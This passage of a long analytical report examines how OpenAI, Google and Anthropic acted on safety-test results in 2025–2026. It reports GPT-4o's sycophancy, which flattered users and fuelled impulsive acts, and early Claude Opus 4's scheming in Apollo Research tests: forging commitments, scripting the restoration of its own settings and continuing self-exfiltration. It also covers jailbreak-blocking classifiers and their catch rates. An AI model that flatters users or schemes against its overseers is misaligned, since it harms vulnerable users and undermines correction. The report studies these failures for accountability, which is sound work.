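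OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of everyone else. OpenAI wrote only that these users seemed to like the model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for their *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that OpenAI had tried several candidates on users, and that the clear winner was one that staff called HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it every day.

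Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, a step they called a "vibe check". Some said it "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style.

The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries remember a more specific warning. They said that the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. The team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never entered the formal review and the decision-makers heard only a vague version of the complaint. If they did hear the specific version, OpenAI's account understates what they knew.

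OpenAI says it then had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of the good results from users, and later said this was the wrong call.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once about unearned flattery. When one of them jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". More seriously, OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also been fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. On Sunday night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

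The previous version, GG, was also sycophantic. Altman had complained publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG's sycophancy was milder, but OpenAI had again given measured improvements more weight than a known problem with behaviour.

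### Why the user trial outranked the testers

Simon Willison (2025), a blogger who read OpenAI's account when it came out, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the vibe checks. Leaders could see from the trial how much users preferred the new version to the old one, but they couldn't tell from "slightly off" how serious the problem was or how many people it would affect. One of Carol Weiss's conditions for instrumental use was that research must arrive in a usable form, and the testers' unease did not. OpenAI also had no sycophancy score with a set limit, so launching was the default and the people who objected had to prove their case.

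It was also reasonable to trust the A/B test. Companies run these tests partly because experts can be wrong about what users want, and a few specialists may dislike a change of tone that suits everyone else. If any tester's unease could stop an update, OpenAI would release very few. Its leaders weighed a vague objection from some staff against a clear preference among users, and most managers would probably have made the same choice.

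The A/B test could not have revealed this fault. People tend to enjoy flattery in the moment, so a model that flatters should do well when users compare answers. OpenAI had also just trained the model on users' thumbs-up ratings, so the test largely measured the same kind of approval the model had been trained to win. This made the good score weaker evidence than it looked. The testers were judging the model by something other than users' immediate approval.

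A trial's averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. In a trial with 10,000 users, that would be seven people. An update could make all seven worse and barely change the average satisfaction score.

The trial also measured the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week, which by April 2025 had become an important yardstick for OpenAI's product team. The blogger ziyunli, in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, quotes a later *Wall Street Journal* article on how OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on people's choices between pairs of answers. Early versions trained heavily this way improved little in science or reasoning, but users loved the model. Engineers kept relying on these preferences in later updates,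 although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. The testers in April were therefore questioning a method that had produced one of the company's great successes.

OpenAI could have treated its testers' feeling as a reason to run another test, though it describes the decision as a choice between launching and holding back because of that feeling. Its rival Anthropic had built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI had one in development. Neither OpenAI nor the *Times* mentions an outside deadline like Google's conference, and OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle. A short delay to measure how much the model flattered people would probably have done OpenAI little harm.

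### What changed after the withdrawal

The testers' warning failed as instrumental use. It arrived before the launch and the people in charge considered it, but OpenAI released the update as it would have if nobody had objected. When OpenAI withdrew the update a few days later, it made instrumental use of other evidence, the complaints and usage data from a product that 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

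Conceptual use followed quickly. In that first explanation, on 29 April, OpenAI blamed the update on too much attention to short-term feedback. Three days later it went much further and wrote that it now understood that problems with a model's personality and behaviour should be able to block a launch, as other safety risks could. It also admitted that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and that this had not been a primary focus. It promised several changes:

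- The safety review would formally treat deception, made-up facts, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch.
- OpenAI would block launches on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good.
- Tests for sycophancy would become part of the launch process, and hands-on testing would carry more weight.
- Some updates would first go to volunteers who wanted to give feedback.
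- OpenAI would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The public reaction would probably have been enough to get OpenAI to add a sycophancy test even without the testers' warning. But the overruled warning was evidence that hands-on testing had caught a problem every metric had missed, and OpenAI's promise to block launches based on testers' impressions follows directly from that.

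Some later evidence suggests that OpenAI retained the lesson. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025, was less validating and challenged delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better at detecting mental health problems, but it still missed harmful patterns that built up over long conversations. OpenAI later cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over behavioural findings.

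But the pressure behind the original decision remained. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Under the new rules, a tester's impression can stop a launch, but someone still has to decide how strong that impression must be to outweigh such a target.

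In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, accusing it of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged. The states also allege that OpenAI tested too little between releases. These are still allegations, but if the states win and a court orders OpenAI to test for sycophancy and act on the results, that would be imposed use.

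## o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro: reports that do not say what result would have mattered

On 16 April 2025, OpenAI released o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The same day, Google published its first safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the public had been using for three weeks. Both companies concluded that their models fell short of the thresholds for severe danger. Neither said what test result would have changed its conclusion, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests could have affected either release.

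### The biology tests behind o3's rating

o3 and its smaller sibling o4-mini were the first models OpenAI launched under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. For biology, the Safety Advisory Group had to judge whether o3 gave novices enough help to count as "High". OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* gives the results of four tests. OpenAI ran them on the launch version and on a "helpful-only" version trained to answer even unsafe requests.

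| Test | Human comparison | o3's result |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on the five stages of making a biological threat | None given | Helpful-only version above 20% at every stage |
| 350 questions on virology experiments that went wrong | Average: 40% | Above |
| 108 questions on finding errors in laboratory protocols | Scientists with doctorates: median 42%, consensus 54% | Below both, except that the helpful-only version with web access beat the median |
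| Questions on know-how that is rarely written down | Experts with doctorates: 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | Above the first, below the second |

o3 scored higher than most individual experts on questions about unwritten laboratory knowledge, but lower than the typical scientist on repairing a protocol. OpenAI learned little from the virology test, because even GPT-4o had scored above the human average. OpenAI also noted that the written questions were becoming too easy to show differences between models.

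OpenAI concluded that o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, but that this risk was limited because those experts already know a great deal. It also wrote that several tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. The committee decided that o3 had not reached the High threshold.

OpenAI did not explain how the scores led to that decision. Perhaps a model has to beat the experts' consensus on every test, which o3 did not do. Or perhaps no score on a written test would have been enough, and OpenAI was waiting for evidence from real novices. Both rules fit o3's results, but they could lead to opposite decisions about the next model. OpenAI sets indicative scores beforehand under its framework, but the system card gives none for biology. The phrase "on the cusp" doesn't help much either, since OpenAI had already used it about an earlier product,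 deep research.

OpenAI gave a clearer argument about the hacking results. It said it ruled out a high risk from autonomous attacks because neither model could complete a simulated attack on a small retailer's network unless OpenAI supplied part of the solution. A reader can guess from this that an unaided success would have counted against the model. But o3 also solved 59% of professional-level hacking challenges when it had 12 attempts at each, and OpenAI called this insufficient without saying what score would have been enough.

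The tests probably did affect o3's safeguards. Before the launch, OpenAI added a monitor that could block answers about biological and chemical weapons, and said its new protections were a response to the models' growing abilities. In a simulation on 309 unsafe conversations collected by testers, the monitor missed four, though the testers had not adapted their attacks to get around it. Because o3 was not rated High, OpenAI did not have to argue formally that these safeguards were good enough.

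### Gemini 2.5 Pro's missing model card

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro free for anyone to use on 25 March 2025, without publishing any safety results. The newsletter Transformer complained in *Google breaks its promises* that the announcement did not contain the word "safety". According to the campaign group PauseAI's timeline, *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, Google's head of product for Gemini said on 3 April that there was no model card because the release was "experimental".

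Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), which followed on 16 April, listed tests that the company had run under its safety framework before release. The card included no results from those tests, but in it Google promised a report on dangerous capabilities "soon". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the document "meager". He suggested that Google either hadn't finished its testing or had decided to withhold results until the model's full release, as Kahn and Nolan (2025) report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Google told them that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate", and that it would publish a fuller report once the model family was generally available.

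In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust". According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), they asked the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers. Google DeepMind replied that the UK's AI Security Institute and others had tested its models, including Gemini 2.5. But Google also told TIME that the institute received Gemini 2.5 only after its March release, so the institute's findings could not have informed the decision to release it.

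The "experimental" label is a weak excuse for the delay. A company can withdraw a preview if something goes wrong, which is a real advantage, but someone planning a cyberattack can use a preview as easily as a finished product.

### An early warning about hacking

By 9 May, Google had added its dangerous-capability results to the card. Google calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels" and sets an alert threshold well below each one. The version released in March had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google judged that Gemini had not reached the critical level, at which a model can cut the cost of a high-impact attack to a tenth or less, but thought a revised version might do so within a few months.

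Google responded by planning to test more often and to speed up its safeguards, though the card does not specify which ones. It kept the model available, as its framework allowed. When it released a new version on 6 May, it repeated some of the hacking tests but skipped new tests in areas where the March version had stayed below the alert. The warning therefore led Google to change its testing schedule.

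Google didn't disclose when it learned of the alert. It wrote that tests of the older Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that 2.5 would stay below the critical levels. That confidence follows from how the alerts work. If one model stays below an alert threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next round of tests will stay below the critical level. This reasoning would have allowed Google to release Gemini 2.5 Pro before it finished testing the model. The May card also dropped the April card's statement that the evaluations took place "prior to release". That may be routine editing, but Bankston's first suspicion remains unresolved. Still, by Google's own measurements, the safety margin worked as intended, since the new model crossed the alert threshold but not the critical level.

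It is unclear how much of that margin remained. The March version solved 4 of 12 hard challenges in Google's main test of hacking skills, and Google wrote that it struggled with "most" of them. The version in Google's June technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, solved 6. Google called this "surprisingly high aptitude", changed "most" to "many", and reached the same verdict. It did not publish how many solved challenges would have changed that verdict.

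Google was willing to delay a product for safety tests that spring. In a May blog post, also titled *Gemini 2.5*, it said it was taking extra time to evaluate Deep Think, a more powerful reasoning mode, and would offer it to trusted testers first. Google gave the mode's advanced abilities as the reason and did not mention the hacking alert.

### Do the reports support the companies' claims?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, reviewed the reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that June. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), he argued that the companies publish their models' scores on dangerous-capability tests, which are often high, and then declare the models safe without explaining how the scores support that conclusion. Anthropic, for example, listed thresholds for many of its biology tests on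 Claude Sonnet 4 but mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant or which tests determined whether it judged the model safe.

He also thought the companies' tests failed to bring out their models' full capabilities. On part of a benchmark of AI research tasks, Anthropic obtained a score of 0.21 from a model that had scored 0.51 when METR tested it, although Anthropic cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable. Google first reported about 0.15 for Gemini on its version of the benchmark, then about 0.72 after switching to a method that gave the model several attempts. Google still concluded that Gemini was below the critical level.

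Stein-Perlman overstated the case against o3. He wrote that o3 matched or substantially outperformed the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests, but it fell short of the experts' consensus on two of them, and the launch version also fell short of the median on protocols. His main complaint still holds. The verdict would have needed little explanation if o3 had failed every test, but the results were mixed, so readers need to know which tests counted.

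Companies can justify withholding the test questions and the model's answers, because details about biological weapons can be dangerous to publish. That is a less convincing reason to withhold the cut-off. OpenAI had already published the scores and the experts' results, and adding the cut-off to the same chart would teach an attacker almost nothing. Where even the scores are too sensitive, companies could give the full results to a government institute and publish a summary, as Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) propose in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*.

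A company's internal reasoning may also be better than what it publishes. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, from November 2025, explains that staff studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years, divided each into seven phases, and estimated how much of the work AI could automate. Similarly careful analysis could lie behind a one-line verdict. A committee may also have good reasons to avoid a fixed cut-off when its tests go out of date so quickly. But Stein-Perlman asked only that companies explain how they read their results and what would change their minds, and a committee that relies on judgement can do that too. If it keeps its reasons private, outsiders can't check whether it settled on them before or after seeing the scores.

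Stein-Perlman also doubted that test results would do much to change companies' safeguards or their decisions about training and release. There is no sign that a test changed either model's release date, which is consistent with his view, but he was probably too pessimistic about safeguards. OpenAI added protections as o3 approached the threshold. In June it told Axios that it was stepping up tests and precautions because it expected some of o3's successors to reach High (*OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025). That August it treated GPT-5 as High in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold.

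### Results before and after safeguards

A company can defend a release by arguing that the model couldn't cause severe harm even if it answered every question, or that it could but the safeguards will prevent it. Bowen and colleagues argue that companies should test models with and without safeguards and report both results, because either result alone can mislead. When a model that refuses questions scores low, it may lack the relevant knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and be refusing to share it. Their survey found that Google had tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with its safeguards on.

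They illustrated the point with chemistry questions. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 both answered 70–75% of a multiple-choice set correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of a set of dangerous requests and o1 with only 10–15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 but scored lower on the multiple-choice questions, at 55% and 45%. Suppose a company considers any score above 60% dangerous. The case for releasing o1 then depends on its refusals and on preventing theft of its weights, GPT-4o needs better safeguards before release, and the other two are acceptable because they lack the dangerous knowledge. If the limit is 80%, all four are acceptable for that reason. Because the same scores can lead to different decisions depending on the limit, companies would need to publish the limit as well as both sets of results.

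One objection to doing this for every model is that a company that has shown a model lacks a dangerous ability arguably doesn't need to prove that the model's refusals work too. Bowen and colleagues answer that the extra test shows whether the same safeguards could be trusted on a more capable successor. A version that never refuses would also be worth stealing, so they recommend strict limits on access to it.

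OpenAI's older framework measured risk with and without safeguards separately. The *o3-mini System Card*, from January 2025, rated the model without safeguards as medium risk and stated that OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards in place. Three months later, OpenAI officially justified releasing o3 on the ground that the model wasn't capable enough. It published some results for o3 both with and without safeguards, including the launch version's refusal of every request for operational planning. But it did not say whether it would have released o3 without its new monitor. If not, the decision depended partly on safeguards that OpenAI never had to defend in a formal report.

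### Clearer rules in 2026?

Google's 2026 documents are better organized on this point. The April version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* has separate steps for the risk a model poses by itself, the safeguards, the risk that remains, and the decision whether to accept it. This is close to the before-and-after comparison that Bowen and colleagues wanted and that a draft of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers had included.

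The verdicts have changed less. ConductAtlas, a document tracker, quotes Google in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* as writing that this 2026 model was better at hacking than its predecessor. Both models had set off the early warning, and Google judged that neither gave attackers enough help to count as critical. The quoted passage does not state what test score would have been enough. Part of the reason may be that nobody knows how to set such a score well. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledged in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that setting and evaluating thresholds for hacking can be challenging. A company could still publish its best provisional cut-off and explain any later change.

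## Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent: protections added when danger could not be ruled out

In May 2025 Anthropic published a numerical cut-off for one of its main biology tests, which OpenAI and Google had not done in their reports that spring. Its new model, Claude Opus 4, scored on the acceptable side of the cut-off. Anthropic still released it under stricter protections than any earlier model, because the company could no longer show that its model was well short of dangerous. In July OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent. Neither company had established that its product could help a novice build a weapon.

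### Planning a biological attack with and without Claude

Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Every model before Opus 4 had run under ASL-2, which includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests and guarding its weights against opportunistic thieves. A model needs ASL-3 protections if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic concentrated on biology, especially pandemics.

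Most biology tests give questions or tasks to the model alone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 also describes a controlled trial with people. The trial measured "uplift", which is how much better someone can do with a model than without it. Groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compared seven developers that July, listed a trial of this kind only for Anthropic.

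The control group scored 25% on average. Participants with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times the control group's result. All participants made critical errors. Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that an uplift of five times or more would significantly increase it.

Opus 4 was therefore just under the lower line. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 score would have put the uplift above 2.8. With so few people in each group, a difference of three points could easily be chance, and Anthropic reported a margin of 13 points either way on both averages. Anthropic concluded that the result was too close to the line to rule out the need for ASL-3.

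The other tests gave a mixed picture:

| Test | Anthropic's cut-off | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8 times; significant extra risk from 5 times | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| First long virology task, five attempts | Below 50% rules the ability out; above 80% indicates it | 83% | 55% |
| Second long virology task, five attempts | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
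| 33 questions on biological weapons | As good as experts on 27 | 17 | 17 |

Opus 4 passed Anthropic's threshold for counting the ability as present on the first virology task. It did slightly worse on the weapons questions than the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had matched the experts on 18 of them, but Anthropic thought the human grading made this test unreliable. Anthropic could no longer learn much from the image questions, because Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts on them. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte spent three days questioning the new models. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but still made mistakes that would have caused many attackers to fail.

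### Why an unclear result was enough

Under Anthropic's policy, a model needs the stricter protections if it reaches a threshold or if the company has "not yet determined" that the model is sufficiently far below one, as Anthropic explained when it announced the decision.

The second condition matters because it is much easier to show that a model lacks an ability than to show that it has one. Anthropic designed most of its tests to rule an ability out. A model that cannot answer written questions about virology is very unlikely to guide a beginner through the laboratory work, but one that answers them well may or may not be able to. Finding out takes slower and more expensive studies, usually with human participants. As models improve, they pass more of the easy tests, and for a while the company can't say whether the danger is present. Anthropic's rule treats a model with this "cannot rule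 out" finding as if it had crossed the threshold. With the opposite default, a company would keep the old protections until somebody demonstrated the danger, and by then millions of people might be using the model.

Anthropic's own policy required the protections once the company could not show that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic described its decision as precautionary and provisional, and said it might go back to ASL-2 if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold, which makes the step sound more voluntary than it was.

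But Anthropic still had to judge whether a model was far enough from needing ASL-3. Sonnet 4 scored in the middle zone on both long virology tasks, where Anthropic's own rule called for more evaluation, and the planning trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably weaker than the final one. Anthropic still ruled out the need for ASL-3 and released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, because the trial showed much less uplift than for Opus 4 and Deloitte's specialists found the model similar to Sonnet 3.7. With a stricter reading of the same results, Anthropic could have applied ASL-3 protections to both Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

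The decision about Opus 4 also began earlier than the May announcement suggests. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company noticed some improvement on biology tasks when it tested Sonnet 3.7. After launching that model, it decided to give its next most advanced model the stricter protections whether or not they had proved necessary, so that it would be ready in time and could start finding faults in its new safeguards. The Sonnet 3.7 results and the general pace of progress therefore did more to bring about the protections than anything Anthropic learned from Opus 4. The Opus 4 tests confirmed that the preparations had been sensible, and Anthropic concluded from them that it did not need the still stricter ASL-4.

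### What ASL-3 added

An attacker would usually need many answers over a long period to get enough help with a weapon, and so would need a reliable way around the model's refusals. Anthropic designed its new safeguards mainly to stop "universal jailbreaks", prompting methods that repeatedly defeat a model's protections.

The main safeguard is a set of separate language models, called Constitutional Classifiers, that monitor conversations as they happen and block a narrow range of material about biological weapons. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and harmless conversations. Slower systems check for anything the classifiers missed, and outside researchers can earn a reward for reporting a universal jailbreak. Anthropic aims to close any gap within days or weeks. Organizations with legitimate reasons to discuss dangerous biology can apply for exemptions.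 In a test with tens of thousands of harmful requests on many subjects, Opus 4 gave some harmful answers about biology when it ran without the classifiers. Anthropic reported that the system blocked all of those answers when the classifiers were in place.

The second half of ASL-3 protects the model's weights, since a thief could run a stolen model without any classifiers. Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls. An employee who needs access to the weights must now give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are so large, this limit would slow a thief down and make them more likely to get caught. The controls are meant to stop criminals, terrorists and corporate spies. The security standard, which Anthropic had narrowed shortly before the launch,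 does not cover determined states or the best-placed insiders.

Anthropic reported that the classifiers added "moderate" computing costs and would sometimes block harmless questions. About 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related tasks, just within the 5–10% it had expected ASL-3 to need.

### Apollo Research's advice against deployment

Anthropic had also hired Apollo Research to test an early version of Opus 4 for scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal against the wishes of the people in charge. Apollo found that this version deceived people strategically more often than any other leading model it had studied. In one test, set at a fictional farming company, the model forged a ten-year commitment to animal welfare with regulators' signatures. It also wrote a script to keep restoring its preferred settings, though the script had a fault and would probably have failed.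 Apollo didn't think the model was capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way, but advised against deploying it "either internally or externally" because it schemed so often.

Anthropic had seen much the same behaviour itself. It attributed most of it to a more general fault in the early version, which obeyed almost any instruction in its system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model). With a suitable system prompt, early versions tried to buy fentanyl and weapons-grade nuclear material in simulated online markets. While investigating, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only set of training examples with harmful system prompts. It put these back and made several other changes to the training. Anthropic later said that its behaviour tests mainly influenced how much safety training it used and how much that training emphasized system prompts.

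The changes appear to have worked on the main problem. When Anthropic asked early versions to help sell sham medical products, they agreed almost every time, while the final version agreed about as rarely as older Claude models. The company had less success with Opus 4's tendency to carry on when a test scenario led it to believe it had already started copying itself off Anthropic's servers. Anthropic addressed this only very late in training and acknowledged that the behaviour was still largely present at release. It relied on its security and on the model seldom starting such attempts unprompted.

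Anthropic released Opus 4 without results from Apollo's tests on the final version. It said it believed, from similar tests of its own, that the model now behaved roughly like others already on the market. Apollo later tested the released model and published a comparison with the early version four weeks after the launch, in *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025). When Apollo simply gave the model a goal, or no goal, the released version schemed about half as often as the early one, though still more than any of the Sonnet models. When Apollo told the model that nothing mattered except its goal, the two versions did not differ significantly.

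Anthropic's assurance was therefore partly right. The company could not easily have checked it by rerunning Apollo's tests, because Apollo had not shared the full details. An evaluator has good reason to keep its tests private, since a developer could otherwise train a model to pass them, but then only the evaluator can check whether a fix has worked. A retest before the launch would have provided that check, but there is no sign that Anthropic waited for one.

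Apollo remained unsure whether its advice had been too cautious. It had not known how Anthropic had trained the model or what protections the model would have, and it found it hard to predict behaviour in ordinary use from simple fictional scenarios. It later wrote that it should have recommended investigating the behaviour and doing more safety training before deployment. Anthropic did most of this before the public release.

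Internal use is less clear. Anthropic's staff used a version of Opus 4 before the launch, and an older Claude model reviewed more than 95% of the roughly 15,000 coding sessions from the first week. It is uncertain how similar that version was to the one that worried Apollo.

This was instrumental use, but Anthropic had also found the problem itself and would probably have fixed it without outside advice. Anthropic's policy set thresholds for weapons, hacking and autonomous abilities but not for deception, so no rate of deception in Apollo's tests would have forced the company to delay.

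### OpenAI's decision about ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites, run code and use a customer's files to carry out tasks, on 17 July 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had classified as High for biological risk. Yet according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

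ChatGPT agent did little better than o3 on the biology tests that OpenAI gave to both. It did not beat earlier models at virology troubleshooting. Its score on unwritten laboratory knowledge was in the same range as o3's, above most experts but below their consensus. It got the best result so far on correcting laboratory protocols, though it still scored below the typical scientist. In April, o3 had narrowly beaten the typical scientist on that test, but it no longer did after OpenAI did more to prevent models from finding the answers online.

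Outside testers found clearer progress. The biosecurity organization SecureBio selected ten very hard biology questions that required searching the scientific literature. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. It was also better at identifying how an attacker could do the most harm with the least effort. Seven experts who tried a version that never refused thought it could save days of research for people with laboratory experience. They also found that it made mistakes that could delay a moderately experienced attacker by months.

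OpenAI said its earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High. It argued that each new improvement might look minor, but several together could carry a model over the threshold. This reasoning helps avoid a real mistake, since a company that compares each model only with the last one can dismiss every small increase and overlook their combined effect. The argument doesn't identify which improvement should count as crossing the threshold, but OpenAI had to choose one, and choosing too early was safer than choosing too late.

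The High classification required OpenAI to defend its safeguards formally, which it had not had to do for o3. It trained the product to refuse all help with biological weapons and to avoid detailed instructions on research that could be used for good or harm. A fast classifier checks all traffic for biology and passes anything relevant to a slower reasoning model that can block the answer. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught 96% of material about biology. The reasoning model caught 84% of the dangerous material in a deliberately difficult set, and about a third of its alarms were false. OpenAI can also ban users and, in extreme cases, report them to the police. It started rewarding people who find jailbreaks and began building a programme to give vetted researchers fuller answers. The Safety Advisory Group, which had recommended the High classification, found these protections sufficient.

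OpenAI's reasoning had changed more than its models' test scores. In April it treated a model on the cusp of the High threshold as below it, and in July it treated a slightly better model as above it. This looks like conceptual use leading to instrumental use, in which OpenAI learned to read a series of results together and then changed its safeguards. But the safeguards drew on more than a year of work and were ready by July, so OpenAI may have found it easier to call a model High once doing so would no longer delay a launch. Both explanations fit the published record, and both may be true.

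### Do biology tests measure real danger?

Both companies may have acted on very weak evidence if the tests are a poor measure of what an attacker could do. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the biology tests of eight developers and found several reasons to doubt them. Models had already reached top scores on most of the public question sets, where high scores are hard to interpret, although low scores are reassuring. For instance, a model may be good at finding the errors that testers insert into published laboratory protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct version.

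Written tests also leave out the manual skill that people acquire only through laboratory work, as did Anthropic's planning trial. Virologists point out that making a virus also takes a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire without attracting attention. Sceptics think these practical obstacles are the main reason amateurs don't build biological weapons, and a chatbot's advice may do little to remove them.

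Secrecy makes the tests even harder to assess. Anthropic's threshold for significant extra risk was five times the control group's score. Ho and Berg noticed that, since the control group scored 25%, the threshold would be 125%. If the maximum score was 100%, no group could have reached it. Anthropic published neither the rubric nor the range of scores, though revealing the maximum would hardly have helped an attacker.

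Ho and Berg still thought that Anthropic was largely justified. They did not see the tests as strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but thought the tests covered enough of the process to make the danger plausible. The sceptics' objections are uncertain too. Some experts told Anthropic that people overstate the importance of manual skill, and many people already have access to a laboratory. Trials with real laboratory work would help, and Anthropic was funding longer studies of this kind. But a trial that supplies the equipment may exaggerate how much the model helps, and a short one may underestimate what a patient attacker could do.

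If Opus 4 was dangerous, waiting for proof before adding protections could have led to many deaths. Adding them to a harmless model would only have meant using some computing power, inconveniencing some biologists and improving Anthropic's security earlier than necessary. When the possible harms are this uneven, weak evidence is enough to justify moderate protections.

The same evidence would less easily justify cancelling a launch, which would cost a company far more than adding safeguards and deprive customers of a useful product. Executives could reasonably ask for stronger proof, which current biology tests can seldom provide. A company that weighed costs and benefits honestly might therefore add safeguards after every unclear result and never withhold a model.

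### The framework working, or only the cheap response?

Supporters saw both launches as examples of how safety frameworks should work. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for choosing the High classification without waiting for definitive evidence. In *Claude 4 You*, the blogger thezvi called Anthropic's response reasonable. At this level of danger, both frameworks required safeguards before release but did not require the companies to stop. Each company put the safeguards in place as promised, so it would be odd to count the launches as failures.

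In 2023 Anthropic pledged not to release certain models until it had adequate safety measures, and Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, described Opus 4 as the first real test of that policy. But Anthropic and OpenAI both had their measures ready when the results came in. Neither had to choose between its framework and its launch date, so the two cases can't show which it would have given up.

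The supporters have the stronger case that the findings mattered. The protections were ready by launch day because both companies had learned from earlier tests that a threshold was close. Without those tests and thresholds, it is hard to see why Anthropic would have built this particular set of classifiers and controls by May 2025. The findings were binding in a modest way, since they led the companies to take on burdens they would probably not have taken on so soon.

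The sceptic is right about how far the commitment had been tested. Anthropic was confident that Opus 4 did not need the much more demanding ASL-4 protections, although it described its work on the dangers at that level as preliminary. That judgement may well have been correct, since Opus 4 did no better than its predecessor on the more advanced biology tasks. But a "cannot rule out" finding at that level would have been much harder to act on, because Anthropic had no ASL-4 protections ready.

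## GPT-5.3-Codex and the legal force of a company's own rules

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs software and the first that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. Within days The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of leaving out a safeguard that its Preparedness Framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. A year earlier the framework had been a voluntary promise, but since January a California law had required large AI developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so the state could in principle take OpenAI to court for a violation.

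### Why OpenAI treated the model as High

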